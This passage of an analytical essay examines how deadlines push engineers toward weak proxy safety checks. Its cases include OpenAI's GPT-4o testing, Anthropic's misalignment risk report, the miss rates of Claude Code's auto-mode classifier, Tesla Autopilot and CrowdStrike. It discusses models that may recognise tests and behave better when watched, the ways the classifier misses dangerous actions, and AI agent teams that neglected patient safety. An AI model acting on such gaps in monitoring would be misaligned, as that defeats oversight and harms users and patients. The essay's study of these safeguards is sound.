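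Rare harmful cases usually make little difference to an average, but here they raised it, so a larger trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Goodhart's law also applies, because training in effect optimized the model for the rating.

OpenAI's decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. An engineer can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix, and a company that held back every update a tester disliked might never release one. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' hunches are right, so outsiders can't tell how much weight this hunch deserved.

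But delaying the update by a week would have done little harm. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle, so users would hardly have missed it, and the testers could have spent the week working out what bothered them. If releasing a seriously flawed update is 20 times as bad as a needless week's delay, waiting does less expected harm whenever the chance of a serious flaw is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Unease among several experienced testers could easily justify an estimate that high.

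The quick rollback is an argument for releasing a model and watching it closely. Two days of ordinary use revealed a problem that weeks of preparation had missed, and OpenAI argues that real use is how it finds such subtle problems. This works for faults that appear quickly and can be fixed by restoring the old version, but Monday's rollback would not have helped someone who had quit a job over the weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement.

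OpenAI promised to make behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" when A/B results look good. This treats a tester's unease the way a sensible firewall would treat the evil bit, acting on the warning without taking its absence as proof of safety. The company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, and undertook to publish known limitations with each update. (It changed its release rules again in 2026.)

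OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline. Time pressure may have made a week's delay seem expensive, but that is a presumption.

### One week of tests in May 2024

The evidence of a deadline is better for the original launch of GPT-4o a year earlier, though most of it comes from unnamed people. The launch was the first big test of OpenAI's preparedness protocol, a set of evaluations meant to show whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to make a biological weapon. Three people told The Washington Post (in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted) that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a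 single week.

A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it".

In April, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team also prepared by rehearsing, and it booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also held back some features. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* mentions that the company delayed the voice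 function until the fall for more safety testing.

The fallback was a good idea, because it let a bad result change what the company released without moving the date. But it depended on the tests finding the problem within the week. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears in one attempt out of 500, and testers can make 500 attempts a week. They would have a 37% chance of missing it after one week and a 5% chance after three. In either case, testers who missed it would report that they found no problem. OpenAI had also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that it would have limited time to study them.

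Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article reports no dangerous result that the testers missed. A fairly harmless model would probably have led to the same outcome even without thorough testing, so this can't settle the dispute. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He is a named source, but he resigned in February, before these tests.

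### What a rating of "low risk" rested on

Newer models have made the judgment harder, because developers now also ask whether a model might pursue goals of its own and hide them, which they call *misalignment*. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks from its models. It had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the assessment.

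Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in certain situations. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, an assessment of the current models' behavior, and monitoring of how staff use them.

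METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

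If a model's risk is rated low because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, the rating becomes less reliable with every improvement in capability, whereas a low rating based on good alignment or monitoring is more likely to hold for the next model. A manager who remembers only the word "low" can't tell which reason applies, and may reuse the rating after that reason has stopped being true.

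METR's doubt about the methods matters even if the rating is right. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and a set of tests passes 95% of aligned models. If the tests also pass 80% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to 8.6%. If they pass just 5% of misaligned models, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. The developer sees the same passing result in both cases. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

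The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The assessment is about Anthropic's models, so their agreement with it isn't authoritative evidence, but any flaw Claude pointed out would be worth checking.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they too were judging a supplier's document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Separately, according to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier.

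METR had much more access to non-public data for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The blog post on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had *saturated*, meaning the models scored close to the maximum. Such tests cannot distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it. None of these sources describes a deadline for Anthropic's assessment.

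### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Many AI products leave the final check to the user, and a click on "approve" is treated as a judgment that the action is safe. Most of the MCP hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had one by default, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people use it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic suspects many users approve commands by reflex.

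The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users skip review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a user may reject a plan for being slow or solving the wrong problem rather than for being dangerous. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

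The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

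The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls the general problem approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of this result, since the testers missed about 83% even early on.

The counts also show that combining the two checks would add little to the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. If every command had needed approval from the classifier and then from the tester, misses would have fallen from 116 to 110. A company that kept the prompt as a second safeguard would be asking users for hundreds of clicks for little added protection.

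### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. A week later, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. By its own figures, people using auto mode on team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more finished code changes. An outside company ran the experiment, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to publish.

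The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so deleting files did them no harm and approving the deletion may even have been sensible. People guarding their own projects would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The gap is so large that their situation probably doesn't explain all of it, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an engineer treats a command aimed at the company's live database.

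Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, so the result answers part of the objection. The comparison is still limited because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

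The comparison also depends on how often sessions in each mode were flagged, which Anthropic didn't report. Suppose its systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. At the published rates, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would lose its advantage.

The experiment measured only misses, because every command it scored was dangerous. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, gives the best figure for false alarms. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Claude Code for Anthropic's employees.

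Anthropic cites one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier works. But even a 0.4% chance of a false alarm per action adds up over a session. If every session contained 25 harmless actions, 9.5% of sessions would still include a block. Gusto's blocks may have stopped dangerous actions, but nobody can tell that from the number of blocks.

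### What the classifier misses

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the cases.

| Published | What the classifier judged | Cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorized | 52 | 17% |
| March 2026 | Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| August 2026 | Dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
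| August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | – | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% and 7% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the classifier improved from one to the other. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did measure an improvement, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. But those attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

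The 17% figure comes closest to ordinary use, and Anthropic called it "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The tester study has many more cases, but the post doesn't give the number of different commands. If the research company used ten commands, a single one that the classifier always allowed could account for nearly all of the 11%.

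Anthropic accepted some of these misses to avoid interrupting people. The classifier's first stage, a fast filter set to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the filter flagged, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

The value of the second stage depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad it is to miss one. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about 0.1 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile as long as a missed harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. That makes it a reasonable choice for most projects, where a block usually just makes Claude try another way, but a bad one where a single command could destroy a company's customer records.

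Anthropic designed the classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the classifier. This works well. In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's history. The classifier treated something that resembled approval as approval of that particular action, much as the permission prompt does with a click.

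An outside test of resistance to planted instructions provides little evidence that auto mode's classifier works. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

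In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier compares favorably with typical users, and the evidence for this is convincing enough despite the study's flaws. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The published data cover only Claude Code, so they support that wider change less strongly.

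When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People may read these prompts more carefully because they are rare and follow a visible problem, but Anthropic has published no figures on this. Anthropic noted in its August post that prompts often arrive in the middle of a project. The users who clicked through may have been hurrying to meet deadlines, but this is an assumption.

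### Pressure on a steering wheel

Tesla's Autopilot used force on the steering wheel as a physical equivalent of the approval click. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. To check this, the car measured the force on the wheel and warned the driver if it detected none.

The hands-on-wheel signal had an obvious weakness because drivers controlled it. InsideEVs explains that in older Teslas, a driver could wedge an orange or a ball into the wheel and the car would register it as hands. Tesla addressed this in later models. But an honest driver could also unintentionally defeat the check's purpose by keeping a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else.

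The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 and examined 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency found patterns in 467 of them. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in the other 145 it left the road because of poor grip.

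According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to brake or steer and did neither. A car going 70 miles an hour travels more than 500 feet in that time. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and judged Autopilot's controls and warnings insufficient in some circumstances.

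These counts show that many drivers failed to react in time while using a system whose safety depended on their reacting. Tesla came close to accepting this in a filing quoted by NHTSA, where it stated that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The counts don't give a miss rate for the steering-wheel check, which would require knowing how often drivers were inattentive and how often the car noticed. They also don't show that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot on than off, which would require comparing similar roads and distances.

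Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software remotely. Teslarati lists among the changes more prominent warnings, simpler ways to turn automatic steering on and off, and extra checks when the driver starts it or uses it away from major highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to the feature. More frequent checks and penalties should help with drivers whose attention drifts, but they do less about drivers who know how to satisfy the sensor, because a stricter rule still depends on the sensor's readings.

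In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. Quartz reported that the agency was concerned about crashes in cars with the new software and about the results of its own preliminary tests. One part of the fix let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the control lever, to make them less likely to confuse driving modes. NHTSA noted that this option was off by default, that drivers had to find it in a menu, and that its testers could switch it on or off while driving. Like Amazon's 80% cutoff for face recognition, this default went against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

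The available documents don't mention a deadline behind Tesla's choice of signal, so we can again only presume time pressure. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry into the recall. In September 2026 a Democratic member of the House of Representatives called on the agency to act against misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

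## Why deadlines lead engineers to substitute

Tesla, Vercel and the makers of coding agents have never said that a deadline led them to rely on a weak signal, so the case that time pressure encourages substitution has to rest on other evidence. That case combines four claims, which may not all be true: people answer an easier question than the one in front of them without noticing, a shortage of time makes people use less information, rushed software teams skip checks and hide it, and organizations come to accept a run of successes in place of a test. The evidence is strongest for the claims about individual minds and weakest for the people who build AI systems, whom hardly anyone has studied under controlled conditions.

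### Answering an easier question

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) explained *attribute substitution*, a theory he had developed with Shane Frederick. Attribute substitution happens when someone sets out to judge one thing, but instead judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily and gives the result as the answer. For example, someone estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year may instead consider how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

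According to the theory, people substitute an easier judgment only when the thing they need to judge is hard to assess, a related thing comes to mind easily, and they fail to catch the switch through slower, deliberate reasoning.

In a 1973 experiment, people read a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, wrote dull prose and had little sympathy for others. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology at major universities, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that the sketch was years old and based on personality tests of doubtful validity.

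The sketch was such poor evidence that the third group should have given it little weight and ranked the largest fields as the most likely. The researchers had deliberately written it to fit small fields, and resemblance correlated at −0.65 with estimated field size. But the group's rankings of likelihood correlated at 0.97 with the rankings of resemblance. Although they knew some statistics, they had judged how much Tom resembled a librarian or an engineer and reported that as a probability.

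The Veterans Affairs tool ranked contracts by how much they resembled a bedside nurse's work, which is a similar substitution. But the experiment doesn't show that deadlines cause substitution. Kahneman mentions no time limit, so the psychology students apparently made the error without one.

The theory suggests how a deadline could make substitutions harder to notice. Kahneman notes that performance on effortful tasks collapses when people have too much else on their minds, and noticing a substitution takes effort. People do little checking even without that pressure. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong, presumably mostly by giving the tempting answer of 10 cents.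 An engineer with 40 alerts to clear before lunch is unlikely to check more carefully than those students did.

The theory also covers only people who don't notice the switch, and many engineers do notice. Google warned in its documentation that its command filter was not a security mechanism, and Sahil Lavingia knew that his script read only the start of each contract. Attribute substitution may better describe the people who later see the result, such as a manager who reads "low risk" and feels that somebody has answered the question.

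### Deciding with less information

Experiments on choice provide more direct evidence about time pressure. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) began with a computer simulation of ten ways to choose among options. The most thorough rule scored every option on every attribute, multiplied each score by the attribute's importance and added the results. A simpler rule, *elimination by aspects*, dropped every option that fell below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then moved on to the next attribute until one option remained. A team choosing a content filter this way might first drop every filter with a high miss rate, then every one that was too slow.

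The researchers broke each rule down into small steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. The thorough rule needed about 160 steps on average and elimination by aspects about 85. They ran every rule on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions and simulated time pressure by stopping it after 150, 100 or 50 steps. They scored the choices on a scale where 0 meant no better than chance and 1 meant as good as the thorough rule would make with unlimited time.

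With a limit of 50 steps, the thorough rule's score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one of the four kinds of problem. Elimination by aspects fell less, from an average of 0.69 to 0.56, and was the best of the ten rules in three of the four kinds. The thorough rule often ran out of time before it had looked at every option, and looking quickly at all of them worked better than studying a few carefully.

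Payne and colleagues also ran two experiments that tracked which information people looked up while choosing. Under time pressure, people largely shifted toward the methods that had worked best in the simulation.

Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, found the same pattern in three experiments. Participants looked up information on a computer display before making a judgment. The researchers created time pressure by either limiting the time for each choice or penalizing slowness. Under high pressure of either kind, a *lexicographic* rule best predicted people's answers. Such a rule uses the most important piece of information, and uses the next only to break a tie. Under low pressure, a rule that weighed all the information predicted their answers best.

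Slowness alone had this effect, which matters for software because engineering teams rarely have a fixed time limit for each decision, but the hours they spend on one check are unavailable for other work.

### When a simple rule is good enough

These experiments support the claim that people narrow the information they use when they are short of time. They don't show that this is a mistake, and in the simulation it was often the best choice available.

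*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) made a broader case for simple rules. It reported a computer contest between several methods that combine a lot of information and "Take The Best", a rule that decides based on a single reason. Later work in the same tradition found cases where simple rules were more accurate than complex ones. Critics reply that using Take The Best requires knowing which reason is best, and finding that out may take much of the analysis that the rule is supposed to avoid.

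Payne and colleagues' figures help show when a simple rule is good enough. When one attribute mattered far more than the rest, a lexicographic rule achieved about 90% of the thorough rule's advantage over chance with roughly 40% of the effort. Adding up the scores without weighting them achieved 89% of the thorough rule's advantage with about half the effort when the attributes mattered about equally.

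The 89% came from problems that could include options worse than another in every respect, which almost any rule will reject. Once the researchers removed those options, some of the simple rules performed very poorly. Safety gates have a similar problem. A quick rule can look excellent on a normal day's commands because most of them are as easy to approve as one that lists the files in a folder.

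The scores are also averages, which can hide rare but serious errors.

A lack of time may justify using less information, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to keep. A simple rule therefore still needs testing on the hard cases.

Telling people to be careful may not help. In experiments where delay cost money, *When time is money* found that people generally adapted well, but those told to put accuracy first earned less on average than those told to save effort, presumably because they kept using methods that were too slow. A manager who keeps a tight deadline and asks for extra care may get a similar result.

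### What rushed software teams leave out

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,414 sources and reviewed the 102 papers that met its criteria. Seven of these papers found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that moderate pressure helped but heavy pressure hurt, and two found that pressure made work less efficient. Nine found that quality declined under time pressure, and three found that it improved.

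Some of these results are weak. One of the nine studies, which covered 31 company projects, found a difference that chance alone would produce about 40% of the time. Two of the three studies that reported better quality found almost no effect. The reviewers also warn of publication bias, since studies that find no effect of time pressure may be harder to publish. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing, partly because anyone would expect spending less time on a job to lower its quality.

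In one experiment, 130 students tested a program by hand. Those with a time limit found fewer faults in total but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several rushed testers working separately could find about as many faults as unhurried ones with 59% less effort. A rushed check can therefore be efficient, but it becomes a poor proxy when a company runs it once and treats the result as if it came from a full test.

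Delays also affect checks more than other work. Testing usually comes last, so it loses time when earlier stages overrun, and the same is true of safety tests just before release. OpenAI's testers had one week before the GPT-4o launch in May 2024. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than any other obstacle. Interviews for another study suggested that developers under pressure skip code reviews, unit tests and documentation.

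A study of a telecom company suggests that time pressure contributes to some kinds of defect more than others. The company blamed it for 40% of defects overall, but for 70% of faulty or inefficient algorithms and only 17% of features that were missing or didn't do what the customer had asked for. A customer notices a missing feature at once, whereas a badly designed algorithm may appear to work. A weak safety check can go unnoticed in the same way, because the product still appears to have a check.

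Some evidence points the other way. In one survey on why finished code departs from its design, developers rated deadlines the least important of the causes listed, and 27% said deadlines never had this effect. In an experiment, people under time pressure were also more willing to report bad news about a project.

### Why a developer might hide a shortcut

Robert Austin, then at Harvard Business School, tried to explain when a developer who cares about quality will secretly lower it. He described an unnamed company whose programmers were running late installing software in a new factory. They met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, and the software failed a few months later. According to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

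The model in Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, has two developers and a manager. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out its steps before testing it:

1. Each developer gets a task. With probability *p*, its deadline is unrealistic. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.
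2. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time.
3. A developer with an unrealistic deadline either does good work and reports a delay, or takes a shortcut and appears to be on time. The manager can't detect the shortcut.
4. A developer who is late while the other appears to be on time pays a career penalty, *C*.
5. If one developer takes a shortcut, both pay a smaller penalty, *Q*, because the company's reputation suffers. If both do, the penalty is somewhat higher, but still less than *C*.

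Suppose one developer has an unrealistic deadline and trusts the other to report delays honestly. Reporting a delay is embarrassing only if the other developer has a realistic deadline, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. A shortcut costs *Q*. Honesty is cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *Q* / *C*.

If *C* is 4 and *Q* is 2, the threshold is 50%. When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer loses 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so the developer takes the shortcut. When 60% are unrealistic, the developer loses only 1.6 by being honest, because being late has become normal.

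This is why extra time in the schedule, or *slack*, doesn't always protect quality. Below the threshold, every unrealistic deadline leads to a shortcut. Suppose a manager adds enough slack to reduce the share of unrealistic deadlines from 60% to 20%. In the model, the share of tasks with shortcuts could rise from zero to 20%, because the few developers who are late would now stand out. More slack would reduce that share, but it would reach zero only when no deadline was unrealistic.

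Austin concluded that managers should keep their private estimates separate from the deadlines they set, and that aggressive deadlines could eliminate shortcuts. His explanation of why people hide shortcuts seems sound, but his advice on deadlines is much more doubtful.

But the calculation assumes the developers trust each other. If the other developer takes shortcuts whenever a deadline is unrealistic, then with the same penalties and 60% of deadlines unrealistic, honesty carries a penalty of 5.2 and a shortcut 2.6. Two developers who distrust each other will both keep taking shortcuts, however common delays become.

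Basten and colleagues tested the model on German students close to graduation. In the first experiment, 48 students only chose between the options on a computer. In the second, 124 students also wrote simple web pages. Both experiments used penalties that set the threshold at 50%. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Experiment | Unrealistic deadlines | Reported a delay when the deadline was unrealistic | Tasks with a shortcut |
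|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36% |

As the model predicts, students were more honest about delays when unrealistic deadlines were common, but they also had more occasions to be dishonest. In the programming experiment, the harshest schedule led to the most shortcuts overall. The paper suggests that time pressure helps developers strive for quality under the conditions studied, but the programming results don't support this if quality means fewer tasks with shortcuts. The upward trend in honesty in that experiment was also not statistically significant when the analysis compared pairs of students instead of individual decisions.

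The model also assumes that developers share the harm from poor quality, but the harm from a weak safety gate often falls on outsiders, such as the patients at a veterans' hospital. *Q* may therefore be tiny compared with *C*. If *Q* is a twentieth of *C*, developers do better by being honest only when more than 95% of deadlines are unrealistic, and no company could plan its work with that many unrealistic deadlines.

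Substituting a proxy is an especially convenient shortcut because it leaves a record that looks like a completed check. A developer who runs a weak safety test can truthfully report that the model passed, instead of having to explain why there was no test.

### When earlier successes replace a test

People take many such shortcuts openly, because their colleagues do the same. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, called this the *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off* in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*. People at work can rarely be both quick and thorough, so they rely on informal rules such as "it is normally OK" and "it will be checked later by someone else". Hollnagel stresses that these rules usually work and that organizations couldn't function without them. But relying on them also occasionally leads to disaster.

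The second rule is a good description of MCP hosts and servers that leave confirmation to each other.

Jens Rasmussen, another safety researcher, explained in 1997 how such habits can get worse over time. He described an organization as working within three limits, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures move the organization toward an accident. People there see rising costs and tired staff every day, but they may not find out where the safety limit is until they have crossed it.

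A team might start by reading every alert from a filter, then read only the high-scoring ones, and finally read only a weekly summary. If nothing goes wrong after one step, the next seems safe.

The best-known study of this process is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had always returned safely, and they gradually came to regard some damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew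 the advice.

Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She argued that they mostly followed the rules, and that over several years schedule pressure shaped what everyone considered normal. If she is right, an investigator who looks only for a deadline in the final week may miss the effect of time pressure.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the same arithmetic used for the test of 300 contracts, 24 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. This estimate also assumes the next launch is like the earlier ones, but Challenger launched in colder weather than any of them.

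### The CrowdStrike outage

Earlier successes were even weaker evidence in the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and checks for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it new detection rules. One of these updates crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024).

Earlier that year CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never needed to read the missing one. One of the rules sent out on 19 July had a specific entry in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist and crashed the computer.

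CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* gives three reasons for releasing the update. The company had tested the new rule type in March, it trusted the program that validated each update, and earlier rules of the same type had worked. The validation program had a bug and passed the faulty rule.

All three reasons were proxies for a direct test of the new rule. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the earlier releases, including three in April, could not show what would happen without one, however many succeeded. They looked like the best evidence because they had run on real computers.

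Installing the July rule on a single test computer would probably have exposed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later upgraded its test procedures and added automated tests for all its existing rule types (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291*, 2024).

CrowdStrike's explanation of the release doesn't mention a deadline. A security company always has a reason to hurry, because attackers may already be using the technique a new rule detects. But we can only presume that this affected the decision.

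### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, often in teams that divide up the work, now write much of the code that engineers release. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team takes as much care over safety as a single agent using the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

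The study compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, usually with about 30 runs of each setup per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

The team's manager had split the job into eight parts. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Each agent had completed its own part, and nobody took responsibility for the result. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. The difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had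 tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one agent responsible for overall safety, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 32 points. These results support the researchers' explanation that responsibility had been divided too widely.

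The results were less clear in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and the same explanation fit them less well. The study tested only Anthropic's models. The AI model that labeled the agents' behavior also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

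Srinivasan and colleagues varied the team's structure but not the time available, so their results don't show that deadlines make agents careless. A manager in a hurry may well divide a job among more agents, and time pressure would then weaken the checks indirectly, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### Hindsight and selected failures

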